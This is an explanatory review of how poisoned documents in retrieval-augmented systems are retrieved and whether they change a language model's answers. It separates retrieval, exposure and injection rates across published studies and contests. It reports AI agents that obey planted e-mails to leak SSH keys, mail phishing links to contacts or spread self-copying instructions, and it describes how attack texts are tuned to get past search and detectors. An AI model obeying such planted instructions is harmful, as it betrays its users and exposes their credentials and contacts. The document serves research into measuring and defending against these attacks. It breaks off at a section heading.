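# Why a poisoned document can be retrieved without changing a language model's answer, and what this means for defences

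## What must happen before a planted document changes an answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for text that matches the user's question, then puts the best matches in the prompt of a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. The collection may be Wikipedia, a company's internal files, a mailbox or the open web. Developers use RAG because a model's own knowledge stops at the date of its training data and because models sometimes invent facts.

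The technique also lets outsiders get text into the prompt, because anyone who can edit a wiki page, publish a website or send an e-mail can add text to a collection that some RAG system will later search. A poisoned passage is text that an attacker plants this way to change the system's output. It works only if the system retrieves it for a user's question and puts it in the prompt, and the model then answers or acts differently because of it. Retrieval and the model's response have separate causes, so a system can be vulnerable at one step but not the other.

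### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant that searches a copy of Wikipedia who the CEO of OpenAI is. In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) derived a typical design from three popular frameworks for building RAG systems. In that design, before the user types anything, a splitter cuts every document into chunks, short pieces that the system indexes separately. In their default configuration, a chunk has 1,000 characters and shares 200 with its neighbour, which lowers the risk that a cut splits the sentence containing the answer.

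An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a set of coordinates for the chunk's meaning. The question goes through the same conversion, or through a sister model. In the notation of Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, the score of a passage p for a question q is

sim(q, p) = E_q(q)ᵀ E_p(p)

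where E_q and E_p are the models that embed questions and passages. The product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so texts on the same subject tend to score high. Nothing in the formula measures whether the passage is true or who wrote it. Some systems rely on, or add, an older method such as BM25, which scores chunks by the words they share with the question.

The search step returns the k chunks with the highest scores, and k is small. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, used five, out of a Wikipedia collection of 2,681,468 texts. A poisoned passage must therefore outscore all but a few of the clean ones. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how hard this was by the similarity between the question and the fifth-best clean document. On a biomedical collection, where that similarity averaged about 0.64,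 their attack text always reached the top five. On a large collection of web passages, the similarity was about 0.82 for questions where the attack text missed the top five, and 0.75 for those where it succeeded.

A passage that the search finds may still not reach the prompt, because other stages can come in between. A reranker, a slower model that reads the question and passage together, can reorder the candidates. In the design that De Stefano and colleagues describe, the system keeps the top k only after this reordering. Filters can also remove candidates. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a test of forecasting systems that run on language models, cites Microsoft's Prompt Shields and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails as products that screen retrieved text before the model answers.

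The remaining chunks go into the prompt. In the simplest arrangement, a template combines them with the user's question, and the model answers from the combined text. Other arrangements have the model answer from each chunk separately and merge the results, or revise a first answer chunk by chunk. The developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's web page all reach the model as text. Developers train models to give the stranger's text the least authority, but this is learned behaviour and can fail.

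An agent is a system whose model can also call tools, so its output may be an action. Chang and colleagues placed one poisoned e-mail in a mailbox with many legitimate messages on the same subject, and a user asked for an ordinary summary. In about 80% of trials, a team of agents using GPT-4o, now an old OpenAI model, ran a script that sent out the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other machines.

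### Believing and obeying

A poisoned passage can change an answer in two ways. The first is a false-evidence payload, which states a wrong fact but contains no instructions to the model. Zou and colleagues give the example of a short, news-like paragraph reporting that Tim Cook, known as the head of Apple, has joined OpenAI as its CEO. The attack works if the model treats the report as true and repeats it in its answer.

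An instruction payload is a command to the model, and using one is called indirect prompt injection. For example, someone could add a sentence to a marmalade recipe asking any AI assistant that reads the page to end its reply with a line of verse. The attack works if the verse appears, even if the recipe is completely accurate.

The model has to believe the Tim Cook paragraph, in the sense of using it as fact in the answer, and obey the recipe's extra sentence. The paragraph competes with accurate chunks that name the real CEO and with what the model learned in training, and it fails if they have more influence on the answer. The recipe's sentence has no such competition because it contradicts nothing. It fails when the model treats it as part of the page, to summarise or skip, rather than as a request to carry out. Knowing the right answer therefore doesn't stop a model from obeying the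 recipe's sentence. The paragraph contains no order, so it can still mislead a model that takes orders only from its user.

Real payloads can combine an instruction with a false claim. In their question-answering tests, Chang and colleagues used an instruction to reply "Yes" to everything, supported by a false claim that the other material in the prompt was misinformation.

Comparing instruction payloads with false evidence by final success alone can mislead, because success also depends on retrieval. On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions with Wikipedia as the collection, Zou and colleagues got the attacker's answer on 62% of questions with instruction payloads and on 97% with their own false evidence. But the search step also returned only 73% of the planted instruction texts, compared with 96% of the false evidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several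 documents, nearly all texts of both types reached the top five, and the success rates were closer, at 93% and 99%. Much of the gap on Natural Questions may therefore come from retrieval rather than persuasive power.

### Four rates and one identity

Keeping the stages apart takes four measurements:

- The retrieval rate is the share of test questions for which the poisoned passage is among the search step's top k results.
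- The exposure rate is the share of test questions for which the passage is in the final prompt, after chunking, reranking and filtering.
- The injection rate is the share of exposed cases in which the attacker's intended output or action occurs.
- The end-to-end success rate is the share of all test questions on which the attack achieves its aim.

The last three are bound together:

end-to-end success rate = exposure rate × injection rate

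This is true by definition, because a passage can affect the answer to a question only if it is in the prompt. The retrieval rate does not appear in the formula, but it sets an upper limit on exposure.

Here is an invented example. A tester plants a poisoned passage for each of 1,000 questions. The passage is in the search step's candidate list for 950 of them, in the prompt for 600, and effective in 90. That makes a retrieval rate of 95%, an exposure rate of 60%, an injection rate of 15% (90 out of 600) and an end-to-end success rate of 9%. Halving the rates has these effects:

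| Change | In candidate list | In prompt | Effective | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 600 | 90 | 9% |
| Search lists the passage half as often | 475 | 300 | 45 | 4.5% |
| Reranker and filters let half as many through | 950 | 300 | 45 | 4.5% |
| Model acts on the passage half as often | 950 | 600 | 45 | 4.5% |
| Exposure and injection both halved | 950 | 300 | 22.5 | 2.25% |

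Halving any one of the rates in the table has the same effect on end-to-end success, provided the other rates stay the same. In practice they may not. A filter that catches crude passages but misses subtle ones leaves behind those most likely to work. If the injection rate among the surviving 300 rose from 15% to 25%, the filter would cut end-to-end success only from 9% to 7.5%, despite halving exposure.

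Different parts of the system affect whether a poisoned passage is retrieved and whether it changes the answer. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested one false-evidence attack on 432 configurations. The type of search, the dataset and the number of passages returned had the largest effects on whether a poisoned passage was retrieved. Returning five passages instead of two raised that chance by about nine percentage points on average. Attack success depended heavily on which language model wrote the answer and how many of the databases were clean. The study covers only 100 pairs of questions and two answering models, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over, though one would expect retrieval and attack success to depend on different factors.

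Some answers contain the attacker's target even without poisoning, and the share that do, called the clean baseline, must be accounted for before crediting the attacker. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) used Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, to answer the same 100 HotpotQA questions with and without poison. The target string appeared in 17 answers without poison and in 60 with the lower of their two doses. Subtracting the totals gives 43, but the better method, comparing question by question, shows that 46 answers gained the target and three lost it. In 45 of those 46, the target disappeared when Dahal and Xiong removed the poisoned text from the prompt, which is good evidence that the poison had caused it.

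Suppose that in the invented example, 12 of the 90 questions counted as successes produce the same output with a clean collection. The attack then caused only 78 successes, so its injection rate falls to 13% and its end-to-end success rate to 7.8%. The identity still holds.

### The gap in both directions

A high retrieval rate with a low injection rate means that the system often retrieves the passage but the model rarely acts on it. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) report an extreme example in *SearchInject*. They selected 104 cases in which one of the five sources in the prompt was a scientific abstract with an embedded instruction, so exposure was 100% by design. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, then judged scientific claims from those sources. Zhou and colleagues could not confirm any case in which either model carried out the planted instruction, whether or not the prompt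 warned that retrieved material was untrusted.

Zero hits in 104 attempts is still compatible with a true hit rate of up to about 3%. Four cases in each condition also remained unresolved, and the researchers settled their scoring rule only after looking at preliminary labels. Some failures may not show resistance, because five outputs that first looked like hits lacked the enciphered text the instruction called for, and the model may have tried to produce it and failed. The same models judged only 38% to 52% of the claims correctly when nothing was poisoned.

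In the opposite case, a passage would almost always change the answer if the model read it, but it isn't retrieved. Chang and colleagues planted their "Yes" payload in 11 collections, one copy per question. It never reached the top five results in any of them, so the end-to-end success rate was zero. They then put a few words in front of the payload, chosen only to raise its similarity to the question. Retrieval became nearly certain on most collections, and most of the 11 language models they tested gave the attacker's answer on almost every question. The payload was the same in both tests, so the models had been vulnerable to it from the start, and the first attack had failed at retrieval.

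Both tests included models from the Qwen3 family, with opposite results. An injection rate therefore depends on the payload and the task as well as the model. Giving a one-word answer on demand is much easier than completing a cipher exercise in the middle of a fact check.

### Two lines of research and their vocabularies

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that an application which feeds retrieved text to a language model blurs the line between data and instructions, and they demonstrated attacks on Bing's chatbot and other systems. They focused on what happens after the model has read the text, including data theft, fraud and messages that spread themselves by e-mail. Much of the later work kept that focus. Chang and colleagues complain that most evaluations guarantee that the poisoned text reaches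 the model, for instance by having the user ask about the "latest email" when the latest e-mail is the poisoned one.

Later the same year, Zhong and colleagues studied the retrieval half. They generated near-gibberish passages that each sat close to many questions in the embedding space. Against Contriever, a widely used embedding model, a single such passage reached the top 20 results for 84% of unseen test questions. They called this the attack success rate, although no language model answered questions in that measurement.

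Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that a planted text must meet together: a "retrieval condition" (the passage must be among the top k) and a "generation condition" (the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads the passage). They then built texts with one part for each condition. They also ran the gibberish passages of Zhong and colleagues through a complete RAG system on Natural Questions. The search step returned 99% of the planted texts, a near-perfect result under the 2023 definition of success. But the attacker's answer appeared for only 1% of the questions, so the attack almost always failed under the end-to-end definition.

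The vocabulary has still not settled, so figures from different papers can't be compared without checking what each one measures. *Vis-Poison* (2026), on systems that retrieve images, reports a "retrieval attack success rate" alongside an end-to-end one. Pereira and colleagues use "poisoning exposure" for a retrieval rate, while Zhou and colleagues use "exposure" only for pages admitted to the prompt. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports a retrieval success rate above 94% and assumes that retrieved text enters the prompt, which is safe to assume only if no step between search and prompt can remove it. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the retrieval figure counts any planted document in the top k, even one written for a different question. The success figure is stricter and excludes questions for which the model already gave the target answer without poisoning.

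Studies also score answers differently. De Stefano and colleagues report around 40% success for most attacks, or up to 60% if answers that give both the right and the wrong fact count as successes. A plain string search can also miscount. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that it finds the target "no" inside "I do not know". It also counts answers that mention the target only to reject it. In Dahal and Xiong's tests without a defence, string matching counted 60 successes, but a second language model judged that only 35 answers endorsed the target, with nine too unclear to label.

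An attack success rate can be higher than a retrieval score because it is a share of questions, while the retrieval score is a share of planted texts. Zou and colleagues also planted plain false statements, with nothing added to help the search. On Natural Questions their retrieval score was 0.48 and their attack success rate was 0.69. They planted five texts for each question. On average between two and three of the five reached the prompt, and one can be enough to change the answer. The share of questions with at least one poisoned text in the prompt, which is the exposure rate used in the identity, must therefore have been well above 48%.

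## How far apart are retrieval and injection in published tests?

De Stefano and colleagues built the typical RAG system described above and attacked it with other researchers' methods for pushing a document up a search ranking, to see how much of the gain in ranking carries through to the final answer. The 2024 study used models that are now old, but it reports both how much poisoned text reached the prompt and what the model then answered.

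### False evidence

The researchers used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each of 119 questions from Natural Questions, along with an article supporting each wrong answer. For each test, they added a malicious article to a collection of the genuine articles and 3,000 unrelated documents. The paper describes the attacks as prompt injection, but the payloads are false evidence, so the results provide little information about whether a model obeys planted instructions.

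By default, Llama 3 8B answered from the six best-matching chunks. A string search then sorted its answers into benign (the right answer), malicious (the attacker's answer), ambiguous (both) and inconclusive (neither). With a clean collection, 75% of the answers were benign and none were malicious, so there is no baseline rate of malicious answers to subtract. With one malicious article in the collection and nothing added to help the search find it, benign answers fell to 43%, and the other three groups made up about 19% each. The article therefore lowered accuracy by 32 points, although the model gave the attacker's answer alone on only about 19% of the questions.

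Most of the attack methods add a short string to the article to raise its score for the target question, and the share of malicious answers depends on where that string goes. A string at the top can land in a different chunk from the false claim, so the search step may return a chunk from the article that contains nothing false. On average, 18.3% of answers were malicious with the string at the top, slightly fewer than for the plain article, and 27.4% were malicious with the string directly before the false claim. De Stefano and colleagues write that the better position "typically doubles" the share of malicious answers, but their averages show an increase of about half. The gain varied a lot by method, with PAT rising from 10.9% to 24.4% and one version of ASC not improving at all. A retrieval rate that counts documents would not show this effect, because the document counts as retrieved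 whichever of its chunks the search step returns.

In the placement test, only two of the five versions came close to the success rate of around 40% that the study reports for most attacks. IDEM, which has a language model write a linking sentence, scored 37.0%, and Query+, which copies the user's question into the article, scored 38.7%. The other three scored between 18.5% and 24.4%, hardly better than the plain article.

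De Stefano and colleagues then combined the settings that had looked safest when they varied them one at a time. This "optimal" configuration used GPT-4 as the answering model, a different embedding model and 12 chunks in the prompt instead of six. Under Query+, benign answers rose from 39% to 61%, mostly because answers that gave both facts became rare. Malicious answers changed much less, falling from 38.7% to 31.9%.

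In this configuration, the method that put the most poisoned text into the prompt changed fewer answers than a method that put in less. Query+ put an average of 3.88 malicious chunks in the prompt and produced 31.9% malicious answers. The other method used a language model to rewrite the whole article in the style of search-engine optimisation (SEO), both to rank well and to make the false answer prominent. It put in an average of only 2.71 malicious chunks but produced 42.9% malicious answers, probably because the rewritten chunks stated the false answer more plainly.

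The comparison is weaker than it looks. An average of 2.71 malicious chunks doesn't show how many prompts contained any, since nearly every prompt could have held two or three, or many could have held four and some none. The rewritten articles may also have been shorter, which would leave fewer chunks to retrieve. The gap between the two methods is 13 questions out of 119, which chance could occasionally produce. In the default configuration, the methods that put more malicious chunks in the prompt generally did get more malicious answers.

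Accurate text in the prompt made malicious answers less common. Prompts with fewer chunks tended to produce more malicious answers, probably because a highly ranked poisoned chunk then appeared with fewer other chunks. But Pereira and colleagues found that a longer list of results is also more likely to include a poisoned passage, so it can raise the exposure rate while lowering the injection rate. The effect on end-to-end success depends on which change is larger.

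De Stefano and colleagues tested the same idea by adding more accurate and malicious documents. For 20 of the questions, they collected five further web pages with the right answer and had GPT-4 write five variants of the malicious article. Two plain malicious articles worked about as well as one optimised for search. With six malicious articles, the attack succeeded on about 60% of questions when the collection held one accurate document and about 45% when it held four. The difference is three questions out of 20, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

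*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), a larger and newer test, reports the exposure rate that De Stefano and colleagues left out. Qian planted one fluent false document for each of 3,452 questions in a collection of 361,000 Wikipedia passages. The poisoned document reached the top ten results for 84.6% of the questions. The model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, read only the first five results, which included the document for 76.8% of the questions. A second language model classified 57.5% of all answers as endorsing the attacker's claim. Dividing 57.5 by 76.8 gives an injection rate of about 75%.

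That figure is too high because Qian's judge counted 21.3% of answers as successes even when the same kind of planted document left out the false claim. Subtracting these leaves successes on about 36% of questions, and an injection rate nearer 47%. The same problem affects Qian's test of the near-gibberish passages of Zhong and colleagues, which are designed only to be retrieved. Qian reports 38.4% success for them, while Zou and colleagues found 1%. Qian attributes such scores for retrieval-only attacks to the shared answering and judging pipeline.

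Qian also varied the size of the collection, from 100,000 to 21 million passages. As the collection grew, retrieval in the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and end-to-end success fell further, from 59.8% to 41.5%. Success as a share of retrieved cases dropped from about 69% to 56%. Qian suggests that the larger collections supplied more genuine text to compete with the false claim after retrieval, which would agree with De Stefano and colleagues' results when they added accurate documents. The results for the largest collections come from a sample of 1,500 questions.

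### Instructions that almost always reach the model

Chang and colleagues (January 2026) come closest to holding retrieval constant while the attacker's goal changes. Once they could get a payload retrieved by adding a few words, they tested what agents did with it.

The agents worked on the mailbox of one employee from the Enron corpus, a public archive of real company e-mails. A language model wrote ten questions that this employee might plausibly ask, and for each one the researchers planted a single malicious e-mail. They ran every test five times, which makes 50 runs for each figure. The e-mails pursued different goals:

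- forcing a fixed answer
- getting the agent to send a message with a phishing link
- getting it to pass on the malicious instructions themselves, as a computer worm would
- sending phishing links to the user's whole contact list
- running a script that steals credentials

The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The ranges cover three ways of making the e-mail more likely to be retrieved: copying in the user's question, adding an optimised string of ten tokens (words or word pieces), or doing both. The last column shows the results when the researchers skipped retrieval and gave the bare payload directly to the model.

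| Goal | Retrieved in top five | Success | Success without the retrieval step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | 100% | 2–16% | 4% |
| Phishing link in a sent e-mail | 56–100% | 38–84% | 77% |
| Instructions that copy themselves | 56–100% | 0–18% | 1% |
| Phishing links to all contacts | 98–100% | 92–99% | 100% |
| Running a script, single agent | 100% | 2–4% | 2% |
| Running a script, team of agents | 100% | 56–80% | 58% |

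Retrieval was almost perfect in most of these tests, but the injection's success rate ranged from nearly zero to nearly 100%. A team that measured only retrieval would have found the mass mailing and the single-agent script equally alarming, even though the mailing almost always worked and the script almost never did.

The order of the goals depends on the model. As a single agent, the smaller GPT-4o mini executed the malicious script in 18–26% of runs, compared with 2–4% for GPT-4o, and passed on the self-copying instructions in about half of runs or more. But it sent the mass mailing in only 58–84%. Chang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is more cautious about text that looks openly harmful, such as the word "WORM" or a script, and more willing to finish what looks like routine office work. This explanation fits the figures, but the team did not test it separately.

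When the e-mail with the phishing link relied on a copy of the user's question, the search step found it in only 56% of runs, partly because the agents rewrote the question before searching. The link went out in 38% of all runs, which makes the injection rate 68% among runs that retrieved the e-mail (38/56). With the optimised string, the search step found the e-mail in 100% of runs and the link went out in 66%. The two injection rates are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference in success came from the search.

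Elsewhere, the added text seems to have changed the model's behaviour as well. The e-mail with self-copying instructions was always retrieved, but the instructions never worked when only the optimised string was added. They worked in 18% of runs when the e-mail also repeated the user's question. With GPT-4o mini, the single agent ran the script in 4% of runs when the bare payload was placed directly in the prompt, and in 18–26% with the versions prepared for retrieval. Chang and colleagues conclude that tests which skip retrieval can underestimate the risk. They also argue that text more similar to the question is more likely to influence the model, but their results don't support this consistently. For the team of agents using GPT-4o mini, the version most similar to the question succeeded least often, at 36%, compared with 54% for the bare payload.

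Chang and colleagues concluded from their earlier question-answering tests on 11 open models that after retrieval "nearly any LLM (regardless of size, family, or tuning) can be reliably hijacked". The 11 models come from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. The claim is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4o results, where a similar payload forced the answer in at most 16% of runs on GPT-4o and 4% on GPT-4o mini. Some of that difference may come from the agent set-up, in which the model fetches the e-mail through a tool, rather than from the models. But even small open models don't always comply, as Zhou and colleagues found in their 104 exposed cases without a confirmed hijack. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that many small models will give a one-word answer when a retrieved passage contains an instruction to do so.

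The jump from 2–4% to 56–80% when a team of agents replaced the single one is also hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues think that teamwork hides the danger, because the agent that runs the code receives it from another agent it trusts and never sees the malicious e-mail. But they also rewrote the payload for this test, following a template from earlier research on multi-agent systems, and used a different software framework. The test therefore can't separate the effects of the payload, the framework and the number of agents. The success rate was already 58% without any retrieval aid, so better retrieval explains little of the jump.

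All of these figures come from ten questions about one person's mail, and 2% is a single run out of 50. GPT-4o is also an old model. To achieve the near-perfect retrieval, the attacker must know or guess which embedding model the system uses. On a collection of financial questions, strings optimised for the smallest Qwen3 embedding model got the payload into the top five for only 10% of questions when the target used OpenAI's model. Strings optimised for OpenAI's model transferred better, averaging 74%. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that rerank the results or combine embeddings with keyword search.

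### Rates that do not multiply

Some agents store records of earlier tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples when a new request comes in. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted false records in such stores. Each record shows a request handled the way the attacker wants, in the hope that the agent will imitate it. The payload is therefore a bad example, not quite a false fact or an order. The user's request must also contain a trigger phrase the attacker has chosen, because the records are built to match it. Chang and colleagues count this requirement among the laboratory conditions that sidestep the retrieval problem.

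Chen and colleagues tested an agent that plans a car's movements, one that answers questions and one that manages health records, and reported three rates for each. Averaged over all agents, models and search methods, they were:

- retrieval, 81.2%: every record that the search step returned was poisoned
- action, 59.4%: after such a retrieval, the agent produced the attacker's target action
- end-to-end, 62.6%: the attack had its intended effect on the outside world

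Multiplying the retrieval rate by the action rate, which resembles an injection rate, gives 48%, well short of the reported end-to-end success rate of 62.6%. Part of the difference may come from the strict definition of retrieval, which excludes cases where only some of the records were poisoned but the attack still worked. More importantly, the end-to-end rate counts a different event.

For the question-answering agent, the target action is a particular phrase in the agent's reasoning, but the end-to-end measure counts any wrong or unhelpful answer. In one configuration with Llama 3, BadChain, an older method that Chen and colleagues included for comparison, filled the search results with poisoned records for 1.2% of requests and produced the target action in none of those cases. Its end-to-end success rate was still 45.1%. The same agent got 49% of its answers wrong with no poison in the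 store, so the attack may have had no effect.

The separate retrieval and action rates are more useful than the end-to-end rate. For the health-records agent with one type of search, retrieval was 98.9% when GPT-3.5 ran the agent and 100% when Llama 3 did. GPT-3.5 then produced the target action, a statement that it would delete a patient's data, in 97.9% of cases, while Llama 3 did so in 21.5%. These are old models, but the comparison shows how much can depend on the model once retrieval is nearly certain. The end-to-end rate was higher for Llama 3 (65.6%) than for GPT-3.5 (58.3%), the reverse of the action rates, which is another sign that end-to-end rates measure something else.

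The records in this study were already in the store when testing began. When an agent writes its own memory, an attacker must first get the agent to save the poisoned record. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, therefore treats writing to memory and retrieving from it as separate operations, which adds a stage before retrieval.

### A public contest with a count at every stage

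The most complete counts come from *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a public contest to attack a simulated e-mail assistant. An entry succeeded only if its e-mail reached the model, escaped detection and made the assistant send a message with the right recipient and content. Entrants knew which defences they faced and learned after each attempt which stages they had passed. The main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, drew about 371,000 entries against two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o mini.

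| Stage reached | Entries | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | |
| E-mail retrieved | 362,000 | 98% |
| Not detected | 180,000 | 50% |
| Assistant called the e-mail tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Correct recipient | 6,100 | 85% |
| Correct content as well | 3,000 | 49% |

If an e-mail counts as exposed once it has been retrieved and has escaped detection, the exposure rate was 49%, the injection rate 1.7% and end-to-end success 0.8%. The largest drop came at the step where the model had to act. More than half of the entries that made the assistant send an e-mail produced the wrong recipient or content, so counting any tool call as a success would have more than doubled the number of successes.

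The 98% retrieval rate is weak evidence about search. In two of the four levels, the user asked for a summary of recent e-mails, and the attacker's message was always among them. In the other two, the assistant searched for relevant e-mails, but it returned ten from a small simulated mailbox, and entrants knew the topic of the user's question.

The contest also recorded how the model responded to e-mails that the detectors caught. About 19% of these made the assistant call the tool, compared with 4% of those that got through. Evading detection seems to make it harder to control the model, because the blunt wording that influences a model is also easier to spot. The detectors caught about half of the retrieved e-mails but 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have fully succeeded, unlike the filter in the invented example above, which let the most effective passages through.

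That contrast is probably exaggerated. Some levels used no detector and relied on spotlighting, which marks the e-mails as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions in them. Every e-mail in those levels counted as undetected, and spotlighting made tool calls rarer. Entrants also adapt their e-mails to the defences they face, so they would have written different ones without detectors.

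The success rate of below 1% understates the risk from a determined attacker, because the entries include repeated drafts and some harmless messages sent to find out how the defences worked. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted how many teams eventually beat each level they attempted. On the hardest type of task, where the attacker had to extract a figure from another e-mail, 60% of teams got past GPT-4o mini when a text classifier was the only defence, and 17% did when all defences were combined. Teams that beat the classifier failed an average of 89 times first, and teams that beat a language model acting as judge failed an average of 506 times.

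The amount of other text in the prompt may affect instructions differently from false evidence. De Stefano and colleagues found fewer malicious answers when the prompt contained more accurate chunks. In the contest, GPT-4o mini was hardest to attack when it read two e-mails and easier when it read ten. This difference would make sense if accurate text competes with a false fact but not with an instruction. The comparison is only suggestive, because the attacker's e-mail was also at the end of the short prompt but in the middle of the long one.

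After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks on models that the entrants had never seen, counting any unauthorised call to the e-mail tool as a success. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5 with reasoning set to high. In a later revision of the paper, they had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the techniques in the collection. Ninety of them worked on GPT-5.4 mini (18%) and ten on GPT-5.2 (2%). These are the most recent models in the tests described here, though newer ones have since replaced them. The researchers did not revise the attacks that failed, so both figures show how often known techniques work on these models, not the most that an attacker could achieve. They also cover only the model's step, so they cannot be compared with the contest's 0.8%.

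### The figures side by side

The table lists the main results. An asterisk marks an injection rate calculated by dividing the end-to-end success rate by the exposure rate. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, no reranker or filter came between search and prompt, so their retrieval rate is used as the exposure rate.

| Test | Payload | Retrieval or exposure | Injection | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
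| De Stefano and colleagues: Query+, Llama 3 8B | False evidence | No rate given; 2.64 of 6 chunks malicious | Not given | 38.7% |
| De Stefano and colleagues: Query+, GPT-4 | False evidence | No rate given; 3.88 of 12 chunks malicious | Not given | 31.9% |
| De Stefano and colleagues: SEO-style rewrite, GPT-4 | False evidence | No rate given; 2.71 of 12 chunks malicious | Not given | 42.9% |
| Qian: Llama-2-7B-Chat | False evidence | 76.8% | 75%*, or about 47% after subtracting the baseline | 57.5%, or about 36% after subtracting the baseline |
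| Chang and colleagues: script, single agent, GPT-4o | Instruction | 100% | 2–4%* | 2–4% |
| Chang and colleagues: phishing link, user's question copied in, GPT-4o | Instruction | 56% | 68%* | 38% |
| Chang and colleagues: mass mailing, GPT-4o | Instruction | 98–100% | 92–100%* | 92–99% |
| Chen and colleagues: average over three agents | False task records | 81.2% (all results poisoned) | 59.4% | 62.6%, but counts other events |
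| Abdelnabi and colleagues: contest, main phase | Instruction | 98% retrieved, 49% also undetected | 1.7%* | 0.8% |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues: replay on GPT-5 | Instruction | Not measured | 23% (any tool call) | Not measured |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues: new attacks on GPT-5.2 | Instruction | Not measured | 2% (any tool call) | Not measured |

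## What can remove a poisoned passage between search and prompt?

The agent tests by Chang and colleagues had no steps between search and prompt. Many systems do, and developers usually add them to improve answers, without attackers in mind. Because of these steps, a planted document can closely match the user's question and still reach the model in pieces or not at all.

### Chunking

Chang and colleagues divide a planted text into a "trigger fragment", which gets the text retrieved, and an "attack fragment", which contains the instruction. The attack can fail if the splitter puts the two in different chunks, which is why the position of the added string mattered in the tests by De Stefano and colleagues. *Neural Exec* (2024), a study of instruction payloads, describes two kinds of failure. The splitter may cut through the payload, or the search may miss the chunk containing it, often because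 the text that would have got it retrieved is now in another chunk. Both failures are more likely when chunks are small.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the settings. Suppose a splitter cuts purely by length, into chunks of L characters that each share o characters with the next, and a payload of p characters starts at a random point. If the payload is no longer than the overlap, at least one chunk contains all of it. If it is longer than the overlap but shorter than a chunk, the chance that no chunk contains all of it is (p − o) / (L − o). For a payload of 300 characters, this gives:

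| Chunk size (characters) | Overlap | Chance that no chunk holds the whole payload |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0 | 100% |
| 512 | 0 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 12.5% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 0% |

These figures are rough because real splitters often try to cut between sentences or paragraphs. Most commercial settings are near the bottom of the table or beyond it. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that Microsoft recommends chunks of 512 tokens (about 2,000 characters of English) with a 25% overlap for its Azure search service, and that Google's RAG Engine and the LlamaIndex framework both default to 1,024 tokens (about 4,000 characters).

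At that size, chunking may not hinder an attack. Chen, Wang and Zhang planted documents of about 220 to 320 words, first whole and then split into chunks as Microsoft recommends. Chunking raised the share of questions for which a poisoned passage reached the top five by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points, and attack success barely changed.

Smaller chunks can do more damage to a poisoned passage. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put three 128-token chunks in the prompt. They trained a language model to write short false claims that still work after a splitter has cut them or a user has rephrased the question. With the full training, the search step returned the poison for 100% of questions and the attack succeeded on 88%. Without the training for splitting and rephrasing, retrieval was still 91%, but success fell to about 60%. If the retrieved poison had remained as effective, success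 would have been about 80%, so most of the loss came after retrieval. This is probably because some retrieved fragments no longer contained a usable claim.

A tester who counts a fragment of a poisoned passage as exposure, even though it lacks the false claim, will record a low injection rate and may conclude that the model resisted a claim that was never in its prompt.

### Reranking

A reranker processes the question and each passage together, so it is better than an embedding search at separating passages that answer the question from those that are only on the same subject. If the search returns 50 passages and the reranker keeps five, the passage that the search ranked first can still be left out of the prompt.

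Reranking should therefore work against the near-gibberish passages of Zhong and colleagues, because those passages don't answer any question. It protects much less against a clear false answer, such as the Tim Cook paragraph, because a reranker does not check whether a passage is true.

Two tests fit this account. When Hu and colleagues added a reranker, their attack's success rate fell from 88% to 78%. The success rate of AuthChain, an older attack that surrounds its false claim with supporting evidence and signs of authority, stayed at about 55%. Chen, Wang and Zhang reranked 50 candidates and kept five, which cut their attack's success rate by three to five percentage points, to between 27% and 38% depending on the size of the collection. Both tests used false claims rather than instructions. A reranker might rank an instruction lower because it does not answer the user's question, but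 an attacker can place the instruction in a passage that does.

### Short lists and approximate search

A smaller k also keeps passages out of the prompt. Chen, Wang and Zhang planted 40 documents per topic in a collection of two million, all promoting the same bad advice, such as juicing as a treatment for diabetes. They asked questions on the topic that they had not used when writing the documents. Reducing k from five to three lowered exposure from 72% to 64%, but success only from 29% to 27%. Many questions had returned several poisoned passages among the five results, so at least one often remained when k was three.

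The search may also miss a passage that would have scored well enough. Comparing a question with every chunk in a large collection is slow, so many systems use an approximate index such as HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). HNSW links similar chunks, and the search follows these links towards the question, scoring only the chunks it meets. With 500,000 documents, this cut search time from 70.5 milliseconds to 0.7. It also reduced retrieval for Topic-FlipRAG, an earlier attack designed to sway answers on a whole topic. On questions the attack had been built for, retrieval was 8.6 points lower than with an exact search, and 17.4 points lower with a million documents.

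### Rewritten questions

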